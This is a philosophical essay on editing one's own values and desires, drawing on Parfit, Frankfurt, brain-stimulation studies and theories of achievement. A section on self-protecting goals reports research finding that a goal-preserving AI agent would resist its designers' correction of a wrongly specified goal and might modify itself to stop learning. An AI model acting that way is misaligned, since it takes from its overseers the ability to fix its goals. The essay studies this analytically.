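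Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill lowers his reluctance to kill by one percentage point. He might decide to take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism, and he may be willing to take more. If each new Gandhi accepts a further drop of five points and no more, the second stops at 90% and the third at 85%. After a hundred pills he has $100 million, has no reluctance left and is killing everyone he sees, although no version of him agreed to lose more than five points.

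The slide depends on each Gandhi being as tolerant as the one before. Suppose instead that each accepts only a fraction *k* of the drop that his predecessor accepted. The total drop is then

$$5 + 5k + 5k^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-k}$$

If *k* is 0.5, he loses 10 points and stops at 90%. If *k* is 0.9, he loses 50. If *k* is 1, as in the story, the sum has no limit and he falls to zero. A series of edits is therefore most dangerous when each one leaves the person at least as willing to make the next. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work this way when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change.

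Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but then he would turn down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he take five pills and then build a fence by swearing to stop at 95%. The oath would make 95% a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line. If he doubted his oath, he could give a friend his most prized possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth pill.

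He has to do this before he takes any pills, because the 95% Gandhi would want the fence at 90%. The penalty also works only while he still cares about his possessions. That may be safe to assume with a pill that affects only his reluctance to kill, but not with a desire surfer's edits, which can change what she would mind losing.

Present bias can cause the same slide without pills. Alexander plans to stop playing the computer game *Civilization* at midnight, but another ten minutes always seems to mean losing almost no sleep, so he plays until sunrise. His remedy is to treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping then and playing all night.

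### The nobleman who distrusts his older self

Value drift is change over time in what an agent cares about, whether or not the agent chose it. Derek Parfit gave an unchosen example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Beck (1989) quotes and disputes it in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent, and she refuses.

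Parfit thinks she is right. On his view, psychological links, such as memories, connect a person to his past, and these can weaken by degrees. If they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later one can't release her from it, any more than a stranger could release her from a promise to somebody who has died.

Beck objects that this reasoning defeats the plan. If the older man is too different from his younger self to release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has aged too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. Beck adds that, on Parfit's principles, she may be the young socialist's widow and no longer the landowner's wife, in which case the document gives her no say. He also points out that the older man has kept many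 of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some of his power to release her.

These objections seem decisive against the idea that losing an ideal is like dying. They don't show that the wife should give in, since she may simply believe that the peasants should have the land. But even apart from Parfit's theory, the promise is flawed because it applies no matter *why* her husband changed his mind. He might have become fond of luxury, or he might have discovered that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. She has promised to treat him as corrupt either way.

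### Whether a will needs fixed limits

The young nobleman considered his ideals essential to who he was, and Frankfurt thinks everyone needs such commitments. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, he describes a culture that admires steadily expanding people's options. He observes that technology keeps adding to what people can do, while ethical and social limits on what they may do have weakened. Self-editing would add options about what to care about.

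Davenport, in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, sets out and answers Frankfurt's argument that autonomy requires limits on what a person can will. Volitional necessity is Frankfurt's term for being unable to bring oneself to will something because of what one cares about. A mother may decide to give up her child for the child's own good and then find that she can't do it. Frankfurt argues that without such limits, a person's decisions would be arbitrary and her will "too empty" to be autonomous. Someone who could change everything she cares about would have no basis left for choosing between one set of cares and another.

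One answer to Frankfurt's problem is that people who can change what they care about don't necessarily want to. A woman who could stop loving her sister by pressing a button can still decide not to press it because she loves her. This answer is enough for most purposes, but it relies on her having some cares that she isn't thinking of replacing. If she considered replacing all of them at once, the problem would return.

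Davenport denies that the problem arises even then. He thinks people can recognise that something is worth caring about before they want it, and come to care about it for that reason. He calls this projective motivation and traces the idea to Kant and Kierkegaard. For example, a man with no interest in music or old people might see that the residents of a care home are lonely and gradually commit himself to playing for them. On this view, he doesn't need a fixed core of cares, because the value of what he might do can guide him.

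The disagreement is about whether anything is worth caring about independently of what people already care about. Davenport thinks some things are, and doubts that Frankfurt could accept this. The answer affects how much of herself a person could safely change. If Frankfurt is right, she should leave her deepest commitments alone, because she can't choose well without them. On Davenport's view, she could revise even those, but should be very careful with any change that might damage her ability to recognise what is worthwhile.

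### Enhancements that make their owner approve

The philosopher Jukka Varelius calls an enhancement self-validating if it changes someone's personality in important ways that she didn't foresee and also causes her to approve of the result. His example is Kelly, an art director who uses neuroscience to become more creative, quick-thinking and cheerful. She expects to remain the same old Kelly, but afterwards she sees the world differently and wants to do things she never expected to want. She is pleased with the changes, but her husband Larry objects that she is pleased only because the procedure made her so.

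Varelius defends Kelly by comparing her with Larry, who gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and began sleeping at least eight hours a night. Larry also became more creative and cheerful, changed in ways he hadn't foreseen, and liked the result. His new personality came from changes in his brain rather than reasoning, yet few people would deny that his approval of it was his own. Kelly didn't know beforehand how she would change, so her original decision may not have been fully autonomous. She does know now, and nobody is controlling her, so Varelius concludes that her approval of the change can be autonomous.

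That conclusion is plausible, but it leaves out whether her approval is evidence that the change was good for her. A person's approval can be her own without being evidence of that. Suppose 95% of the people the procedure helps say they are pleased, and so do 95% of the people it harms. Larry then can't use Kelly's approval to judge whether it helped or harmed her. His own approval of jogging does count as some evidence, because he would probably have complained if jogging had made him miserable.

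Frankfurt cares even less about where approval came from. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that what matters is whether a person identifies with her attitudes now, whatever caused them. He is replying to Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. According to Davenport, Frankfurt insists that even higher-order desires implanted by someone else keep their authority, a view Davenport finds highly counterintuitive.

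Frankfurt describes a man who loves his son and is horrified by a sudden desire to kill him. Frankfurt says that the man has no reason to shoot his son, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh, because he doesn't identify with the desire. On this view, an edit that made him embrace the desire would seem to give him a reason to shoot. Anyone who finds that absurd has to consider either how the desire arose or whether it is worth having, as well as whether the man now approves of it.

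### Goals that protect themselves

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will avoid changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument succeeds. In the paper's example, an AI agent is tasked with winning at chess, and a bug lets it replace its goal with one that gives the highest possible score to everything.

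Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now, and would win only 5% after the edit because it would no longer care which moves it made. (These figures are invented.) Whether it makes the edit depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | How it scores a future game | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it edits its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 0.60 | 1.00 |
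| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will play as it does now | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the edit will change its play | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Formally, it values an action *a*, taken after a history *h*, at

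$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u + \gamma V^{\pi'}\right]$$

Here *u* is the value of the next step by the agent's present goal, γ (between 0 and 1) discounts the future, and *V* is the value, by the same goal, of everything after that step if the agent follows π′, its policy after it changes itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original goal in all the situations that come up.

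An agent therefore keeps its goal if it foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by the goal it has now. When Gandhi plans to stop at 95%, he judges by his present values but forgets that they will have changed by the time he decides about the sixth pill. A realistic Gandhi would foresee the whole slide and either refuse the first pill or build the fence. Desire surfers also lack this foresight, because they don't know what their edits will make them want.

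Keeping a goal has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to correct a goal they had specified wrongly. If the designers had meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. A person who met both conditions perfectly would have a similar problem. The nobleman would keep his ideals for life, but only by refusing to let anything he discovered change what he cared about.

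The proof also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every change it can make to itself. People who edited their own minds would know far less than that, at least at first. A new power to change desires could therefore make their values less stable until they learned to predict the effects of using it.

### Whether power steadies people's values

Some advocates of raising human intelligence expect foresight and values to improve together. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a 2025 essay on human intelligence amplification, argues that people with more power generally get more of what they value, and that having good values depends partly on understanding, which takes brainpower. It allows for exceptions, such as people who sell cigarettes, and acknowledges that strong amplification raises the problem of value drift. It also argues that few possible outcomes are good and that most ways of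 rearranging a mind would damage it. That last point seems to favour caution, since a careless rearrangement could presumably damage a person's values too.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about people who extend their brains with computers, is more optimistic. It claims that "value stability scales with introspection". People can observe their own minds, so those who gained both intelligence and self-knowledge should be able to notice and correct drift in their values. The essay proposes that the added computation should pass through ordinary brain activity every few layers, so that users can keep observing it. It offers no data for the claim about introspection. It also defines value stability as roughly a tendency to act decisively to protect humanity's long-term deliberation about its values, so someone could have stable values in this sense and still lose most of what she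 used to care about.

A person can also notice a change without wanting to reverse it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* mentions a woman who found that an electrode in her brain produced erotic pleasure, and who kept pressing the button until she was neglecting all her obligations. She could presumably tell what was happening. As Suber's drinker illustrates, self-knowledge helps only someone who still wants to use it. One reader of the essay suggested choosing people who had kept promises when doing so required great sacrifice and offered no prospect of reward, and making only small changes, one at a time. The reader worried that general kindness might turn into a plan to replace existing people with happier ones, whereas a commitment to particular people might survive.

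The essay also asserts that ordinary people are bad at keeping their values when they suddenly become powerful. Experiments give this only limited support. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some people to recall having power over someone and others to recall someone having power over them, then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew an E that looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second group. This suggests that feeling powerful makes people less likely to take another person's point of view.

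Some findings in this field have not held up. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap (2010) reported that adopting expansive postures changed the hormone levels of their 42 participants and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried this with 200 people, who reported feeling more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking didn't change. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their identity, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This fits the idea that power lets people act on values they already have. But these studies mostly concern brief feelings of power or minor differences in it, so they are poor evidence of how decades of real power would affect someone's values.

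### Telling learning from corruption

Several tests could help to decide whether a change in someone's desires is learning or corruption. Each of them gets some cases wrong:

| Test | Corruption that can pass | Learning that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Would her earlier self approve of the result? | A vain man becomes as ruthless as he always hoped to be | A boy of eleven who dislikes girls falls in love at sixteen |
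| Does her later self approve? | A machine becomes violent and likes it | A man learns how his company treats its workers and wishes he still didn't care |
| Did she agree to every step? | Gandhi takes a hundred pills | A conscript loses his prejudices in a barracks he never chose to enter |
| Did reasoning produce the change? | A clever friend argues someone into cruelty | Larry becomes kinder because he sleeps properly |
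| Is she still open to reasons? | A half-pacifist Gandhi hears every argument but gives too little weight to other people's lives | A woman comes to love a child so much that no argument could make her abandon him |

Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self would rule out many bad changes, but it would also rule out growing up. For small or temporary changes, it may be enough that the later self approves and is still open to reasons. Stricter tests make sense for changes that could hurt other people or that the person may be unable to undo.

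A person can also set a test before the change, so the change can't affect it. She could write down which discoveries would justify wanting something different. The nobleman could have told his wife to release him if she became convinced that the gift would hurt the peasants, but not if he merely told her he had grown up. The test fails for discoveries nobody could describe in advance. At eleven, the boy couldn't have listed what would make him fall in love.

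Kelly could also ask Larry, a friend who knew her before the edit and hasn't had it himself. His standards haven't changed, which is useful, but it also means he may object to any change at all, perhaps simply because he misses the old Kelly.

If many people have already had the same edit, she can check whether their approval depends on how it turned out for them. Some of them will have lost friends, jobs or health because of it. If those people are as enthusiastic as the rest, she shouldn't use her own enthusiasm to judge whether the edit has harmed her.

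## Whether the change can be undone

Kelly may eventually agree with Larry that her edit was a mistake. Whether she can then go back depends on four things:

1. Can anyone physically reverse the change?
2. Will she want to reverse it, now that it has altered what she wants?
3. Can she afford to, if her work, skills or marriage have come to depend on it?
4. Who may decide, if she and other people disagree?

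A change is one-way if the person or machine it changed will no longer want to undo it, though people often call a change reversible if somebody could physically reverse it. A machine that has edited itself into liking violence won't want its old code back, even if somebody has stored a copy. Undoing a change can also take time. A shopkeeper who has relied on a calculator for years can stop using it whenever she likes, but her mental arithmetic will take longer to come back.

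### What an exit is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Because development can't be undone and people may later learn that the wilderness was worth more than they thought, leaving it alone for now has some extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and people might learn more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how it relates to the value that later economists found in postponing business investments. The argument is clearest for all-or-nothing choices and can fail when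 people are choosing how much to develop.

Being able to undo a change, like waiting, lets a person learn before she commits herself. Suppose a woman is considering an edit with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −12, judged by the values she has now. If she can't undo it, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If she can undo a bad result early, for a total loss of 3, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Being able to undo the edit therefore adds 3.6, three times what the edit is worth without that option.

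She gets this benefit only if she would use the exit. Let *a* be the chance that, after a bad result, she comes to approve of it and keeps it. The edit is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4\,[12a + 3(1-a)] = 4.8 - 3.6a$$

| After a bad result | Value of the edit |
|---|---|
| She can't undo it | 1.2 |
| She stops it at a total loss of 3 | 4.8 |
| She has a 50% chance of coming to approve and keeping it | 3.0 |
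| She is certain to approve and keep it | 1.2 |
| She stops it, but relying on it has raised the total loss to 9 | 2.4 |

If she is certain to approve of a bad result, the exit is worth nothing, even if it works perfectly.

This calculation uses her earlier self's values, so it still counts a loss of 12 when she is content. Someone who gives weight to her later contentment would count a smaller loss. The exit would then be less valuable, because it would prevent a smaller loss.

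She could wait instead and see how the edit turns out for other people. If after a year she knew for certain which result she would get, she would go ahead only if it was the good one, and her plan would be worth 6 minus whatever she loses by waiting. That is better than trying the edit and leaving if necessary, as long as she loses less than 1.2 by waiting. But she may not be able to learn what she needs to know from other people's experience.

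### Trying an experience that can't be imagined

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes them. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, they love it, and they say no human could understand what it is like. You can't imagine it well enough to know whether you would enjoy it, and the change would alter what you enjoy. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by estimating how good the new life will feel. They can still decide whether they want to discover what that life is like.

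If Paul is right, the woman can't get her 60% and her +10 by imagining life after the edit. She can still check how other people fared after the same edit, as Kelly could.

A trial could tell her more. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a current through them relieves the symptoms of disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The older alternative destroys a small piece of brain tissue. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) argues that stimulation has an advantage when treatment may be transformative, because patients can experience its effects without committing to them permanently.

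His main example is a man with Parkinson's whose stimulator made him manic and unable to make decisions about his treatment. When doctors switched it off, the mania subsided but he could barely move. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward with mania and reasonable movement. While the stimulator was off, he chose to have it turned back on.

The man's choice is better evidence than Kelly's approval of her edit, because he had experienced both conditions and chose while the stimulation wasn't affecting his judgement. But he had to rely on his memory of being manic, and a short trial can't show what ten years would be like. Many transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, can't be tried even briefly.

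### What switching off restores

Pugh also distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from changes that a person can control. A cold is temporary, but nobody can end it at will. A patient who can stop and restart her treatment has more control over her life than one who must wait for a side effect to fade.

Some, but not all, effects of brain stimulation are reversible in both senses. Inserting the electrodes can scar brain tissue. Pugh mentions two patients who developed epilepsy after stimulation for chronic pain. In another study, some patients whose movement disorder had been treated with stimulation for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after the stimulation stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. Pugh doesn't find this result very troubling, because the patients had years to change their minds and the lasting effect was good.

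The location of the electrodes may also affect whether the effects last. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* reports an experiment on an animal model of obesity. A month after stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in satiety, the animals had reduced levels of molecules linked to the brain's ability to adapt. Animals with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, showed similar changes in brain metabolism whether or not they had received any current. The electrodes themselves probably caused those changes, so switching off the current wouldn't have prevented them.

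Patients may worry more about changes to their personalities than about scars. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's, before surgery, to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Typical answers were humour, kindness, independence and mental ability. The patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, rated these characteristics before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 showed clearly more of at least one valued characteristic after six months, and only four showed clearly less. The care partners' ratings gave similar numbers.

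Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging pattern in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. They asked 17 patients, typically four years after treatment began, how they had changed. Twelve said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of the patients' relatives thought the patients had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Merner and colleagues' study is better evidence about the treatment because it assessed people's personalities beforehand and didn't rely on memory. But neither study had an untreated comparison group, and Parkinson's can itself change personality.

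Scharfenort and colleagues also found that eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, meaning more helpful and trusting, while relatives tended to report the opposite. A man who thinks he has become kinder won't see that as a reason to switch off the stimulator, even if his wife finds him more suspicious.

Switching off a brain implant also doesn't restore everything that changed while it was on. According to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a French team reported in 2006 that 65% of patients had a breakdown in their marriage or relationship within two years of getting an implant, and that 64% wanted to leave their careers. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness. If so, turning the device off would bring back the symptoms but might not repair the relationship.

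### Back-ups, living wills and time limits

Suber's imagined machines could reverse an edit more completely than any patient can, by restoring a back-up copy of their code. He thinks this leaves open whether anyone else may restore the copy for them. A machine could write a "living will" authorising its friends to restore it if an edit goes wrong. The friends may act on the will if it defines failure clearly enough that they are carrying out the machine's wishes and not their own. If the edit has left the machine unable to make decisions, there is a case for restoring it even without a living will. Suber compares this to restraining someone long enough to explain that the bridge ahead is unsafe.

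The hardest case is a machine that is still competent and likes what it has become, though its friends regret the change. Suber argues that restoring it would be paternalism, limiting its freedom for its own good. He compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to the conversion. The comparison is persuasive if the machine can still reconsider, as the convert can. But an edit could remove that ability while leaving the machine otherwise competent, and its contentment would then be a weaker reason to leave it alone.

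Suber also suggests edits that expire after a set time. Any harm the machine did to other people could outlast the edit, so he would have it experiment only when it has no important work or can't hurt anyone. The time limit also needs a rule about renewal, which he doesn't discuss. If the edited machine may renew the edit, a contented machine will probably keep renewing it, and the limit will fail when it is most needed. It would be safer to let the edit lapse before the machine decides whether to renew it. The machine could then decide by its old values, with a record of what it did and felt under the edit, much as the man with Parkinson's decided with his stimulator off.

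A machine could instead try an edit on a copy of itself and then compare the two versions. But the copy would presumably be a person too, so deleting it if the edit failed might be murder, and the copy might want to delete the original.

### One weak moment and one strong one

All these safeguards depend on somebody setting them up before the edit. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, machines will help any adult alter his own mind. A father warns his son, who is about to come of age, that an adult can destroy his own memory or judgement in one rash moment, and that nobody may cure him against his will. Yudkowsky considers this the great flaw in Wright's utopia, because people would have to resist temptation at every moment of their lives.

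Even very rare lapses add up over a long life. Suppose a woman has a weak day once in every 10,000 days, at random, and on such a day she would ask for a ruinous permanent edit. Her chance of getting through 100 years without one is

$$0.9999^{36{,}500} \approx 2.6\%$$

If the machines acted only when she repeated her request exactly a week later, her chance of ruin would fall from about 97% to about 1 in 2,700. This assumes that one weak day doesn't make another more likely. Depression can last for months, so a waiting period has to be longer than the mood it guards against.

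Yudkowsky would prefer the machines to offer less help. He hopes that people who had to learn enough neuroscience to edit their own brains would by then be wise enough not to ruin themselves. He distinguishes forbidding people a power they have grown into from handing it to them before they are ready. One reader replied that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not strong evidence that someone will use it well. Another pointed out that making a change is easier than working out what has gone wrong with it. Both objections seem right, since even a brilliant neuroscientist can have periods of poor judgment.

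Other readers argued that a single strong moment could protect someone against all her weak ones. In the novel, people can sign a contract that authorises somebody to protect them, by force if necessary, from addictions and other harmful changes to their own minds. The woman in the example is strong on 9,999 days out of 10,000, so she could almost certainly sign before her first weak day. One reader objected that a person could cancel the contract in a weak moment. It therefore protects her only if cancelling is difficult.

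Permanent protection is also irreversible, and a person could choose it foolishly. The richest man in Wright's novel has fixed his values forever, and a reader calls him as out of touch as a crusader in modern Rome. A guardian able to delay an edit for several months, but not forbid it, would keep the woman from acting on most bad moods and still let her change her mind for good reasons.

### When other people want to undo the change

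A person may also have to give up a change she wants to keep. Rita Leggett, an Australian who had had epilepsy since birth, received an experimental implant in 2010. It read her brain activity and warned her of a seizure in time for her to take medication. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, this stopped her seizures, and for the first time she felt she had a self she could trust. Three years later the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The implant had to come out because the company could no longer help if the battery died, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Leggett wept when she spoke about it six years later.

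Not everyone in the trial wanted to keep the implant. Hannah Galvin's device detected up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She hated the constant warnings, became depressed and was very relieved when surgeons removed the device. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 patients. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, one ignored it, and one said it made her feel she had no control. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) reports that one participant suffered lasting trauma after losing her implant.

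Leggett's approval of her implant is stronger evidence than Kelly's approval of her edit, because a doctor could check Leggett's claim that the device prevented her seizures. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case. A woman's brain stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to keep it running. Her happiness may be worth having for its own sake, but it is poor evidence that she would have wanted this result beforehand.

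Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on removing such devices. Of these, 83% reported partial or complete removal because of medical complications, most often infection, and 44% reported faulty hardware. A patient may therefore lose a device even if she wants to keep it. Removal can also be dangerous. Some people with Parkinson's became so ill after losing their stimulators that they nearly died in intensive care.

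Consent given before the operation may not settle whether someone should lose the device later. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) separate two questions that a single signature usually covers: whether the patient validly consented to the implant and its eventual removal, and whether her consent to removal still has authority after she has come to depend on the implant or to experience it as part of herself. They appeal to Paul's idea, since nobody can know beforehand what losing such a device will be like. But many medical treatments change people, so Zhao and Lin also rely on the fact that an implant may become part of how someone acts. In one interview study, for example, a patient stopped saying that she had moved the robotic arm and started saying that she had moved her arm.

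Zhao and Lin propose asking patients again at several points, such as when they have learned to control the device and when the study is about to end. Leaving a study wouldn't automatically mean surgery to remove the implant. If the implant had become part of how the patient lives and acts, she would keep it by default, unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors couldn't manage. Zhao and Lin claim only that a change of mind doesn't show the patient has become less autonomous, not that she has become more so. Psychiatric directives apply mainly when a patient can no longer decide, whereas enforcing an old agreement to removal would override a patient who still can.

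That argument is sound, but it might not have saved Leggett's implant. Zhao and Lin would let a patient keep a device only if somebody could maintain it, and NeuroVista was closing. They cite a study of 44 researchers and patients that found no clear standard for what should happen to implants after a trial. They also warn that a device may become obsolete or make it harder to fit a newer one. A patient like Leggett would need somebody to set aside money before the surgery to maintain the device.

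The value of an implant therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's reliability. In the earlier example, the edit was worth 4.8 when the woman controlled the exit. If the change is instead an implant, and the manufacturer fails in a quarter of the cases where the implant works, she loses a total of 3 in those cases instead of gaining 10, and the value falls to 2.85. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* also raises the question of whether manufacturers should keep property rights over a device that has become part of someone's body. If they do, the buyer of a memory implant could need their permission to go on thinking as she does.

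### The cost of keeping everything reversible

Being able to undo a change can be very valuable, but reversibility also has drawbacks. Pugh points out that destroying brain tissue, if it works, gives the patient a lasting benefit without the risks of maintaining a device. For someone who is confident about the result, a permanent change may be better.

Reversibility may also make people less satisfied. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students choose one of two of their own prints to keep. They told some students that the choice was final, and others that they could swap the prints within the next few days. The students who couldn't swap later liked their print more. People didn't foresee this, and most preferred being able to change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert propose that people make the best of a result when they are stuck with it.

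A person might therefore be happier with a permanent edit than with a reversible one. But the students liked their prints more because they were stuck with them, not because they had chosen better. Someone stuck with a harmful edit might also grow content with it, so her satisfaction would be a poor reason for having made it permanent. A photograph is also a much smaller matter than a change to one's mind.

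People can also give up too much to keep options open. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) designed a computer game in which players had a limited number of clicks and could earn money by clicking inside any of three rooms. Moving to another room used up a click. In one version, the doors of rooms that a player neglected shrank and then vanished. Players kept going back to save doors they had little reason to want, and earned less as a result. They kept saving doors even when they knew what the rooms paid. Shin and Ariely found some evidence that the players disliked losing a door more than they valued the flexibility it gave them.

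Someone who practises an old skill every week in case she gives up her implant may be doing the same thing. In the invented example, the exit adds 3.6 at most, and only 1.8 if there is a 50% chance that she would come to approve of a bad result and never leave. The effort of keeping the exit open shouldn't outweigh that gain. Once she has had the implant long enough to be fairly sure that it suits her, the exit is worth even less, and the practice time might be better spent on something else.

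Like other commitments, a self-modification can fail in its purpose if it is too easy to undo. A drinker who could turn off a craving-suppressing implant at will might do so before a party. It would make sense to require a month's wait before the implant turns off, with an emergency switch at the hospital in case of side effects.

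## Goods that depend on effort and limits

A change can work as planned, leave a person's desires alone and be easy to undo, and still deprive her of something she values. Suppose a woman has wanted to climb Everest since childhood, and somebody offers to fly her to the top. She would get there much sooner, but many climbers would refuse because they want to climb the mountain, not just stand on it.

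### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, outlines a theory that explains the refusal. An achievement is a process that ends in a product, such as a finished novel or arrival at a summit. The process has to be difficult, and the person has to cause the product competently, which requires understanding what she is doing. The product may be worth nothing. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement for anybody, but tying his shoelaces is one for Jim, who has one arm, because it is hard for him.

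Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of an achievement doesn't come entirely from its product, even when the product is a cure for cancer. She draws on perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise the abilities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will. People exercise reason when they act competently and the will when they do something difficult, so a power that removes the difficulty removes part of the achievement's value, even if the product is just as good.

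She measures difficulty by effort, but counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise someone who gently rolled a ball between her hands for long enough would outdo a hockey player. Suppose we rate a climber's effort *e* from 0 to 10 and count only the part above 6. A climb that takes *h* hours then has a difficulty of

$$D = h \times \max(0,\; e - 6)$$

With invented figures for the final day on Everest:

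| Way up | Hours | Effort | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, without bottled oxygen | 12 | 9 | 36 |
| On foot, with bottled oxygen | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| As a passenger in a helicopter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On foot, with bottled oxygen, by a harder route | 12 | 9 | 36 |

Bottled oxygen halves the difficulty of climbing Everest, but the climb is still an achievement. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay used it on the first ascent in 1953, and Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler made the harder climb without it in 1978. A passenger flown to the summit by helicopter achieves nothing, though her pilot might, because the thin air makes it very hard to land there. Didier Delsalle did so in 2005.

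A common reply, illustrated in the last row, is that stronger people can take on harder tasks. Forsberg and Skelton make this reply in *Achievement and Enhancement* (2020) and add that enhanced people usually still have to work. In their example, Susan takes a drug that helps her concentrate, studies as hard as ever and becomes a physicist. They accept that she might have achieved more without the drug. But running shoes and good coaches also save effort, and hardly anyone objects to those. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban enhancement to protect achievement. It helps the climber less if she wants to climb this mountain by this route, because a harder route somewhere else may not mean as much to her.

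An aid can also undermine competence. Forsberg and Skelton imagine Larry, who wants to give to effective charities but keeps choosing ones that merely make him feel good. Peter secretly corrects this by putting a drug in Larry's tea. Larry's giving improves, but he doesn't understand why, so the improvement probably isn't his achievement. Bill has a device implanted for the same purpose, but he knows what it does and still has to work at giving well, so his improvement can be his own achievement.

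### Straining and excelling

If difficulty depends only on a person's own effort, very able people achieve surprisingly little. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that on Bradford's account, Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a nine-year-old does by struggling through a mile. He has proposed instead that we judge difficulty partly by how likely an average adult is to fail. By that standard, a violinist whose implant lets her play Paganini effortlessly may achieve more than she did before.

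Both standards seem to reflect something people want. Someone who enjoys testing herself has more to lose from a power that makes everything easy than someone who wants to play Paganini beautifully. Most musicians probably want both and may not find out which they want more until they have the implant.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel also doesn't measure achievement by effort alone. He says nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trained harder than Michael Jordan would deserve more acclaim. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he does complain that when a baseball player hits home runs on steroids, our admiration shifts to his pharmacist. But he objects mainly to the wish for mastery. He thinks people should appreciate their talents as gifts, since nobody fully earns them, and that enhancement expresses a desire to control what we should be willing to accept. In his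 view, parents who design a child find it harder to welcome whatever child they have. He adds that if people could choose their abilities, the successful might also feel less obliged to help the unsuccessful, whose limited abilities would no longer look like bad luck.

The case of the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta shows that this objection differs from the one about effort. He won seven Olympic medals with the help of a rare mutation that gave him unusually many red blood cells. A rival who reached the same red blood cell count by doping would work just as hard, so Bradford's account gives no reason, apart from the cheating, to rank the rival's race lower. Sandel can still distinguish the two by saying that only Mäntyranta's blood was a gift.

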